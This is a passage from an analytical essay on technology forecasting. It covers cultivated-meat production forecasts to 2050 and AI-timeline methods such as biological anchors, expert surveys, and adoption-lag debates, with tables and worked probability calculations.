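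The method used to combine the answers tends to lower the combined forecast. Dullaghan and Zhang converted each probability to odds, took the geometric mean and converted the result back to a probability. If three people give an event chances of 40%, 5% and 1%, their simple average is 15%, but this method gives 7%. The method is reasonable, particularly when a very low probability reflects real knowledge. But a reader who sees only the combined 9% chance of 50 million tonnes by 2051 would not guess that two panellists put it above 40%.

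The economist also noticed that a table in the panel's reading material seemed to overstate CE Delft's price for one growth factor a thousandfold, apparently because of a units error. Dullaghan agreed that it looked like a typing error but doubted that it had much effect, because it was unclear which panellists had used the table.

A more serious objection was that the report presented cost studies as if they were predictions. The highest figures in those studies are what production would have cost with the ingredients and prices of the time. The biologist added that the field had advanced by August 2025, when at least eight products had been approved and companies claimed costs of less than $20 a kilogram. The panel had given only a 52% chance that more than 250 researchers would be working on cultivated meat in 2036, and she thought more than 250 already were.

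Both evaluators also thought the questions overlooked luxury foods and blends of cultivated cells with plants, which could make a company profitable long before cultivated meat reached a million tonnes. That criticism is fair for an investor, but it matters less for someone asking when farmers will stop raising animals, because foie gras and caviar are a tiny part of the meat supply.

The objections are strongest against the 2051 forecasts. Even the economist expected, like the panel, that sales would not reach 100,000 tonnes by 2031, and nothing since has made that figure look more likely.

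### Where the industry stands in late 2026

On 17 November 2026 Upside Foods launched its chicken in Californian restaurants, offices and universities. The company says its 20,000-litre tanks can produce more than a million pounds of chicken a year (Ataman, 2026, *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*). VegNews' *You Can Now Order $19 Lab-Grown Korean Fried Chicken Starting This Week* lists it on eight menus, with dishes from $12. Grocery shops do not stock it yet, according to Food Processing's *Upside Foods Says Its Cultured Chicken Is Being Sold in California*.

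A million pounds is about 450 tonnes. This is capacity, not sales, and it includes soy protein, pea fibre and olive oil as well as chicken cells. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Upside would not say how much of the product is cells, only that they are second on the ingredient list, after water. Even if all of it counted as cultivated meat, output would have to grow about 220-fold to reach 100,000 tonnes by 2031, nearly tripling every year.

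The price is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the product sells for $15 a kilogram, contains 30% cells, and its other ingredients cost $2 a kilogram. Upside could then spend up to $45 a kilogram on cells and still cover its ingredient costs. With a modest subsidy, a blend could therefore sell at the price of organic chicken even if pure cells cost $50 a kilogram, Du's estimate for 2036.

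Elsewhere the amounts are smaller or the products are pet food. The Australian company Vow sells cultivated quail and foie gras, and Wildtype supplies salmon to some American restaurants. Opeyemi's *Lab-Grown Meat Is Hitting Grocery Shelves* reports that Mission Barns sold meatballs made of plant protein and cultivated pork fat in one Californian grocery shop for one day in November 2025, at $13.99 for eight. In Britain, Meatly's chicken cells are already in pet food, and BusinessGreen's *Lab-grown Wagyu gets tails wagging with regulatory approval for UK pet food* (2026) reports that Ivy Farm has permission to sell its beef for pet food too.

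The European Union has not yet approved any cultivated meat as human food. Its food safety authority could give its first scientific opinion on a cultivated meat, duck cells from the French company Parima, in early 2027, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *A very good time to invest* (2026). Parima's chief executive says the company can now produce tonnes of cells, up from grams seven years ago.

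Private investment has fallen by 95%, though, according to FoodIngredientsFirst. The Dutch company Meatable closed in late 2025 because neither its shareholders nor new investors would fund it, while another Dutch company, Mosa Meat, raised $17.6 million, according to AgFunder (2025). That sum would pay for a few years of research but not for a factory that could compete with a poultry company. Good Meat, Eat Just's cultivated-meat business, had already stopped commercial production in the United States in 2024.

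Eight American states now ban sales: Florida, Alabama, Mississippi, Montana, Indiana, Nebraska, Texas and South Dakota. South Dakota's governor vetoed a permanent ban before signing one that lasts until June 2031, according to Ojo's *8 States Now Ban Lab-Grown Meat*. The bans in Indiana and Texas expire in 2027 unless legislators renew them. Italy and Hungary also have bans. Upside challenged Florida's ban, but a federal appeals court ruled that federal meat inspection law does not override it, according to Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026).

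About a fifth of Americans live in the eight states with bans, and just over half of them live where the ban is temporary. The current bans would therefore lower the American ceiling by at most a fifth. They could do more harm by discouraging investors, which would delay parity everywhere.

### A forecast for 2050

This section forecasts how many tonnes of cultivated animal cells people will eat in 2050, and what share of all meat and seafood that will be. It counts only the cells, so we don't have to decide whether a blend is meat. We assume that people will eat 750 million tonnes of meat and seafood in 2050, which is near the low end of what Dullaghan and Zhang's figures imply. Like their forecast, ours assumes that transformative AI does not arrive first.

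- *Parity.* A large plant makes cells for no more than the meat they replace, with probabilities of 5% for 2035, 20% for 2045, 20% for 2055 and 55% for much later or never. The total of 45% is close to the earlier result for three linked advances, which here are a cheap medium, food-grade equipment that stays sterile, and dense growth in large tanks.
- *Ceiling.* It has a 30% chance of being 5% of all meat, if cells remain an ingredient and a luxury. It has a 50% chance of being 20%, if they also replace much minced and processed meat, and a 20% chance of being 50%, if they make convincing whole cuts.
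- *Speed.* The midpoint comes 20 years after parity, and the takeover time is 20 years. This is much faster than margarine's takeover in the United States.
- *Sales without parity.* If parity is distant or never comes, there is a 20% chance that buyers who pay extra still take more than 100,000 tonnes.

The chance of parity in 2035 is low because output would have to grow extremely fast. Under these assumptions, the share at parity is 1/82 of the ceiling, which is 1.8 million tonnes if the ceiling is 20%. To reach that from Upside's 450 tonnes by 2035, output would have to multiply by 2.5 every year. Reaching it by 2045 would take growth of about 55% a year, which is still very fast.

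Combining the three dates with the three ceilings gives nine possible tonnages. The first column below shows the total probability of the tonnages above each threshold.

| Tonnes a year | Forecast for 2050 | Panel, by 2051 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | 56% | 46% |
| Over 1 million | 29% | 31% |
| Over 10 million | 8% | 18% |
| Over 50 million | 1% | 9% |

The two columns measure slightly different things, because the panel counted only products that were mostly cultivated. The forecast is more optimistic than the panel's about small volumes, mainly because it counts blends and luxury foods, but less optimistic about large ones. Growing from 450 tonnes to 50 million would take increases of more than 60% a year for 24 years. One panellist had dismissed 10 million tonnes by 2036 partly because even solar power, with large subsidies and falling prices, had not grown as fast as that would require.

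The mean is 3.3 million tonnes, or 0.44% of all meat. A few very successful cases pull it far above the median, which is a little over 100,000 tonnes. A newspaper could therefore report the same forecast as "millions of tonnes by 2050" or "almost nothing by 2050".

### The inputs that matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. In the fast case, the midpoint comes 10 years after parity and the takeover time is 10 years, while in the slow case both are 30 years.

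| Change | Mean share in 2050 | Chance of over 1 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44% | 29% |
| Every probability of parity half as high | 0.22% | 15% |
| Every probability of parity 1.5 times as high | 0.66% | 44% |
| Ceiling certain to be 5% | 0.10% | 25% |
| Ceiling certain to be 50% | 1.0% | 45% |
| Slow spread | 0.24% | 23% |
| Fast spread | 1.4% | 25% |

The speed and the ceiling have the largest effects on the mean because they determine how big the successes are, but the probability of parity has the largest effect on the chance of passing a million tonnes. Speed hardly affects that chance. The fast case gives a slightly lower chance than the original forecast because a steeper curve means less use before parity, which lowers the 2050 figure if parity comes in 2055.

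The forecast also depends on the date of parity. If every date is five years later, the mean falls to 0.17% and the chance of a million tonnes falls to 19%.

In the fast case, people switch about as quickly as RethinkX expects. Even at that speed, cultivated cells would make up only about 1.4% of meat in 2050 on average, because the forecast gives early parity a low probability. RethinkX therefore disagrees with the forecast mostly about when parity will come.

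RethinkX's 2019 forecast for cattle runs to 2030. Cultivated beef cannot make much difference to the herd by then. Aleph's steak will not reach restaurants in Singapore until 2027, and Ivy Farm's beef is for pets. The Rethink Priorities panel gave an 8% chance that sales of meat from cow cells would reach even 100,000 tonnes by 2031. If cattle numbers fall sharply by 2030, the cause will have to be something else, such as drought, disease or cheap milk protein from microbes.

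Removing the condition about AI would also change the forecast. Suppose transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving before 2050, and would raise the chance of a million tonnes to 60% by working out how to grow cells cheaply. The overall chance would then be 0.7 × 29% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 38%. Both new inputs are guesses, and such an AI might equally find a better way to make protein than growing animal cells.

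Some evidence could improve the estimate of parity within a few years. An independent audit of what Upside spends on each kilogram of cells would be far more useful than the menu price of its fried chicken. Metaculus (2025) has an open question on the average cost of cultivated chicken across all large plants, with dates from 2026 to 2051. A plant that ran 20,000-litre tanks more than a quarter full of cells, without pharmaceutical cleanrooms, would justify a higher probability. Dullaghan said in 2022 that he would change his mind if Humbird visited Upside's factory and then said his own study had been too conservative.

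## Machines and the work of the brain

Forecasters have predicted dates for the replacement of human thinking more often than for any other biological function. RAND's panel expected a machine to score above 150 on an IQ test by 1990, and since 2016 thousands of AI researchers have answered surveys about when machines will outperform people at everything. Nearly all of these predictions are about when machines will be able to do the work. Employers might hand it over soon afterwards or decades later, and forecasters disagree about that delay at least as sharply as about when machines will be capable.

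### From the brain to a date

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. In her draft report, she estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. During training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Cotra assumed that arithmetic was the scarcest input, so she estimated the date by comparing the amount required with the amount a developer could buy.

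She began with the brain, which she took to do about 10^15 operations a second, the top of Christiano's range. She then asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. Because that question has no single answer, she used six, which she called anchors. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives the details.

The lifetime anchor counts the operations one brain performs from birth to age 32, which is about 10^24 over 10^9 seconds. Cotra raised the median to 10^28, partly because engineers' products are usually less efficient than nature's. The lower figure would also have given a good chance of being transformative to AlphaStar, a system that was not transformative and played the computer game StarCraft.

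The evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt set out the calculation in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Multiplying 10^16 seconds by 10^21 animals alive at any moment and 10^4 operations a second for an average animal gives 10^41 operations. Cotra assumed that the average animal was about as clever as a nematode worm.

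Three more anchors assume a neural network that does as much arithmetic as the brain for each second of experience. A network that size has a very large number of parameters, and bigger networks need more training examples. The computation required is then roughly

operations per second of experience × number of examples × seconds of experience per example.

Cotra called the last quantity the effective horizon length, which is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Feedback is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take years for one that is learning to run a company. She considered short, medium and long horizons, and each thousandfold increase in the horizon multiplies the requirement by about 300. The genome anchor also uses the brain's speed and a long horizon, but only as many parameters as the human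 genome has bytes.

To project how much computation developers could afford, Cotra assumed that its price would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the arithmetic required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. Together, these trends multiply the computation developers could afford, counting the gains from better algorithms, by about 2^(1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2), or 2.5, each year.

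Suppose a developer in 2025 could afford the equivalent of 10^27 operations with 2020 algorithms. The medium-horizon anchor is 7.5 powers of ten higher. If the amount a developer can afford grows by 0.39 powers of ten a year, it will reach the anchor in about 19 years. The table gives the same calculation for every anchor, at this rate and at a faster one.

| Anchor | Operations required | Cotra's weight | Date at 2.5-fold yearly growth | Date at 10.7-fold yearly growth |
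|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2028 | 2026 |
| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10^32 | 15% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2040 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2044 | 2032 |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10^37 | 20% | 2051 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2061 | 2039 |

The last 10% of the weight covers the chance that all six anchors are far too low. In Cotra's full model, transformative AI had an 8% chance of becoming affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The median was later than the middle of the table's first column of dates, mainly because she also spread each anchor over a wide range and limited the trends, such as by capping spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, partly because she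 had lowered the bar to AI that could do most of the work of AI research.

### The objections, and the parameter that was wrong

Many critics challenged the evolution anchor, the strangest one. Ahuja and Schmidt list proposals that would change its figure to anything from 10^41, if simulating the animals' environment takes little compute, to 10^60, if a computer has to simulate the whole earth molecule by molecule. Their own upper bound is about 2 × 10^40. The argument matters less than it seems to, because the evolution anchor's date already falls after the median. Raising the anchor from 10^41 to 10^45 would delay that date by about ten years at the slower rate but hardly move the median.

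The method is weaker where it corrects for engineers being worse than nature. This correction relies on comparisons like Christiano's, and nobody has shown that the gap is similar across technologies or steady over time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejected this method of forecasting. He thought that the amount of computation the brain does was no useful guide to what a different design would need, and that if the existing approach to AI wasn't going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would find another one first. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds no such switch to a new approach so far. Progress has come mostly from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed.

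The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model could really depend on one or two trends. He was thinking mainly of the falling price of computer chips and mentioned Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress almost as an aside, but that forecast turned out to be the main mistake. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on it. She relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the arithmetic required for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a transformative model to be harder than progress on a narrow test. But image recognition was a fairly easy task with little left to gain, and algorithms for the most advanced models have improved much faster.

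According to the retrospective, Cotra expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch's later estimate is 3.0 times. Epoch also estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year. Multiplying Epoch's two figures gives the 10.7-fold growth in the table's last column. In 2023 Tom Davidson produced a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, with a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into that version in 2025, the median became 2030.

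The 2030 date is also a forecast, so it doesn't prove that 2052 was wrong. The faster growth can't go on for long, because a training budget that starts at $1 billion and triples every year reaches $300 billion, about 1% of American GDP, in a little over five years. The later dates in the last column are therefore too early unless chips or algorithms improve faster once spending slows.

The retrospective is less convincing about horizons. It argues that the shortest ones are ruled out because AI can already do tasks that take people hours, according to tests by the organisation METR. But those tests measure how long a task a trained model can finish, whereas Cotra's horizon is how much experience it takes during training to tell whether a change to the model improves it. If anything, language models are evidence for short horizons. Developers begin by training them to predict the next word,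 which gives immediate feedback, and they can now do work that takes a person hours.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the method in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Using it to set bounds is sensible. Cotra thought the model's probabilities were too high for arrival by very early dates, because it ignored obstacles such as regulation, and too low for arrival by later dates, because researchers would have found other routes by then. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, pointed out that the model used single values for trends that should have been ranges. A range for algorithms that included both 1.3 and 3.0 would have given much more weight to the 2030s.

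### All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts surveys researchers directly. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and tells respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Each forecast is therefore a date for reaching both functional and cost parity across all these tasks, with no time added for adoption. Unlike Japan's surveys, this one has no second question about when the technology will be used.

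AI Impacts also asks when every *occupation* will be fully automatable. This question, too, is about what machines could do (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The table gives the years by which the chance reaches 50% in the combined answers.

| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
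| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two columns contradict each other. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. It was 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024.

The definition of full automation doesn't support reading the gap as the time that adoption takes, although some respondents may have read it that way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this mistake when it describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. Respondents also answer questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon, before the question about all occupations, which may bring the hardest jobs to mind. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek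 lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the newest survey, the researchers don't know why the gap is so large.

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* says that its headline date "biasedly" leaves out the conceptually similar question about occupations. Quoting 2042 alone gives only the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. The five-year change in the forecast between the last two surveys is also small compared with the effect of replacing "tasks" with "occupations" in the question.

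The analysis also adds uncertainty. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts fit a curve to them and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgement. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 20 years and a 20% chance within 40, but doesn't say when the chance would reach 50%. A logistic curve through those points reaches 50% in 74 years. If the analyst instead assumes about the same chance every year, the curve reaches 50% in roughly 125 years.

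AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest results, but its respondents answered in December 2024, before the models of 2025 and 2026 existed. Portfolio reports that about 10% of the researchers invited replied. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list. Researchers at those companies might well have given earlier dates.

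The direction of change is still informative. In 2016 the all-tasks date was 45 years away, and eight years later it was 18 years away. By contrast, the date forecast by Japan's stem cell experts moved later by about as much time as had passed. Prediction markets and models based on computation now put general AI in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, though their definitions differ from the survey's.

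### Whether institutions or software set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a long lag. They treat inventing AI methods, making useful products and spreading those products through the economy as separate processes. Methods can improve quickly while products take decades to spread, because people and organisations have to change how they work. For example, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rearranged the factory floor around many small motors.

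Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest change where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital can't tell from a benchmark how a system will fail on its own patients, and one widely used tool for predicting sepsis missed about two thirds of cases in practice. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used during only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The slow spread of factor C supports their view, since it worked but drug companies had little reason to switch.

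The strongest reply is that the historical delays came largely from equipment. Someone had to build each tractor, and a farmer had to pay for it and find work for it. An office can use a new AI model on the computers it already has, so the formula for equipment wearing out doesn't apply to the buyer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, adds in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that firms could avoid much of the reorganising. He expects "drop-in remote workers", systems that read a firm's documents, join its calls and use its ordinary software as a new employee would. On this view use could jump, because firms already know how to take on employees and the drop-in worker may arrive while most of them are still struggling to fit earlier models into their routines.

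AI can also do part of the work of introducing AI, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's records, running the tests and drafting the evidence for a regulator. Existing firms don't all have to change, because new ones can start with AI and take their customers.

How much this shortens the lag depends on which delays AI can reduce. If AI speeds up a fraction *a* of the work by a factor of *k*, the whole job takes 1 − *a* + *a*/*k* of the original time. Suppose an insurer needs six months to build a claims system, a year to test it on real claims and eighteen months to get approval. If AI does the building ten times faster, the total falls only from 36 months to about 31. If it also halves the testing time, the total falls to about 25 months, 18 of them spent waiting for approval. If the job needs no approval, the same improvements cut the total from 18 months to less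 than seven.

There is a similar dispute about how much AI will speed up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence for a large speedup mixed, because researchers work with vague goals and wait a long time to learn whether an improvement works. In a pilot study it cites, AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% that six years of progress would happen in two years within the next few years, while skilled general forecasters gave 8%. If even AI companies, which have strong reasons to use their own products, face such delays, other firms will probably face longer ones.

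### What the current figures test

METR measures the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. That length rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The rise is strong evidence that capability hasn't stalled, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it has.

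*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked at work closer to ordinary jobs. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI on over 6,000 text tasks drawn from a US government list of what each occupation involves. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Progress was broad and gradual, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few kinds of task. If this trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97% on most text tasks by 2030. A Fisher–Pry line through the 60% and 70% figures gives about 93% by mid-2030.

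These figures are for answers of "minimally sufficient" quality, which is a lower standard than functional parity. Reliability also matters more in a whole job than in one task. A model that gets each step of a ten-step job right 95% of the time, independently, gets all ten right about 60% of the time. Someone still has to check the result, and the cost of checking can cancel much of the saving.

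ChatGPT's growth is evidence of how quickly people will try a product that needs no new equipment. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, less than three years after launch. Tractors spread far more slowly, so the optimists are right that initial adoption can be very fast. But a weekly user may have asked only for one recipe, and the count doesn't measure how much of anyone's work ChatGPT does.

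In US Census Bureau surveys that asked the same question, about 18% of businesses said they used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. A Fisher–Pry line through these figures, with a ceiling of 100%, gives a takeover time of about 12 years, with half of firms using AI by late 2029. Rounding alone makes the takeover time uncertain. It would be 9 years if the true figures were 17.5% and 22.5%, and nearly 16 if they were 18.5% and 21.5%.

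A 12-year takeover would be quick compared with tractors or fibres, but it would only measure how quickly firms start using *any* AI. Even among American farms that had adopted tractors, four fifths still kept horses or mules in 1940. In the Census figures, a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its whole claims department, so the figures can't show how fast machines are replacing human work.

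Software is a good place to look for AI's effect on output, because programmers adopted it early and few of them need a regulator's permission. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads had not risen to match. At the top of that range, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. This favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since reviewing, testing and deciding what to build seem to have become the bottleneck. The extra activity may still lead to releases later, or some of it may be worth very little. Another year of data on releases and downloads would help show whether output is lagging behind coding activity or has reached a limit.

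Working hours are a better unit for the dispute than firms or users. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveys experts and the public every month about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. According to Portfolio, its experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%. Both figures count hours in which a person is still working, so forecasting replacement requires a narrower question.

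One such question is whether, by the end of 2035, machines will settle half of an industry's written customer enquiries without a person. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance that machines first match staff on quality and cost in 2027, a 30% chance for 2030, and a 20% chance for some time after 2035. The forecast is then 80% if machines take over half the enquiries within five years of matching staff, and zero if that takes fifteen years. If the two lags are equally likely, the forecast is 40%. Moving the 50% from 2027 to 2030 wouldn't change any of these results, so knowing how many enquiries machines already settle is more useful for this question than another benchmark result.
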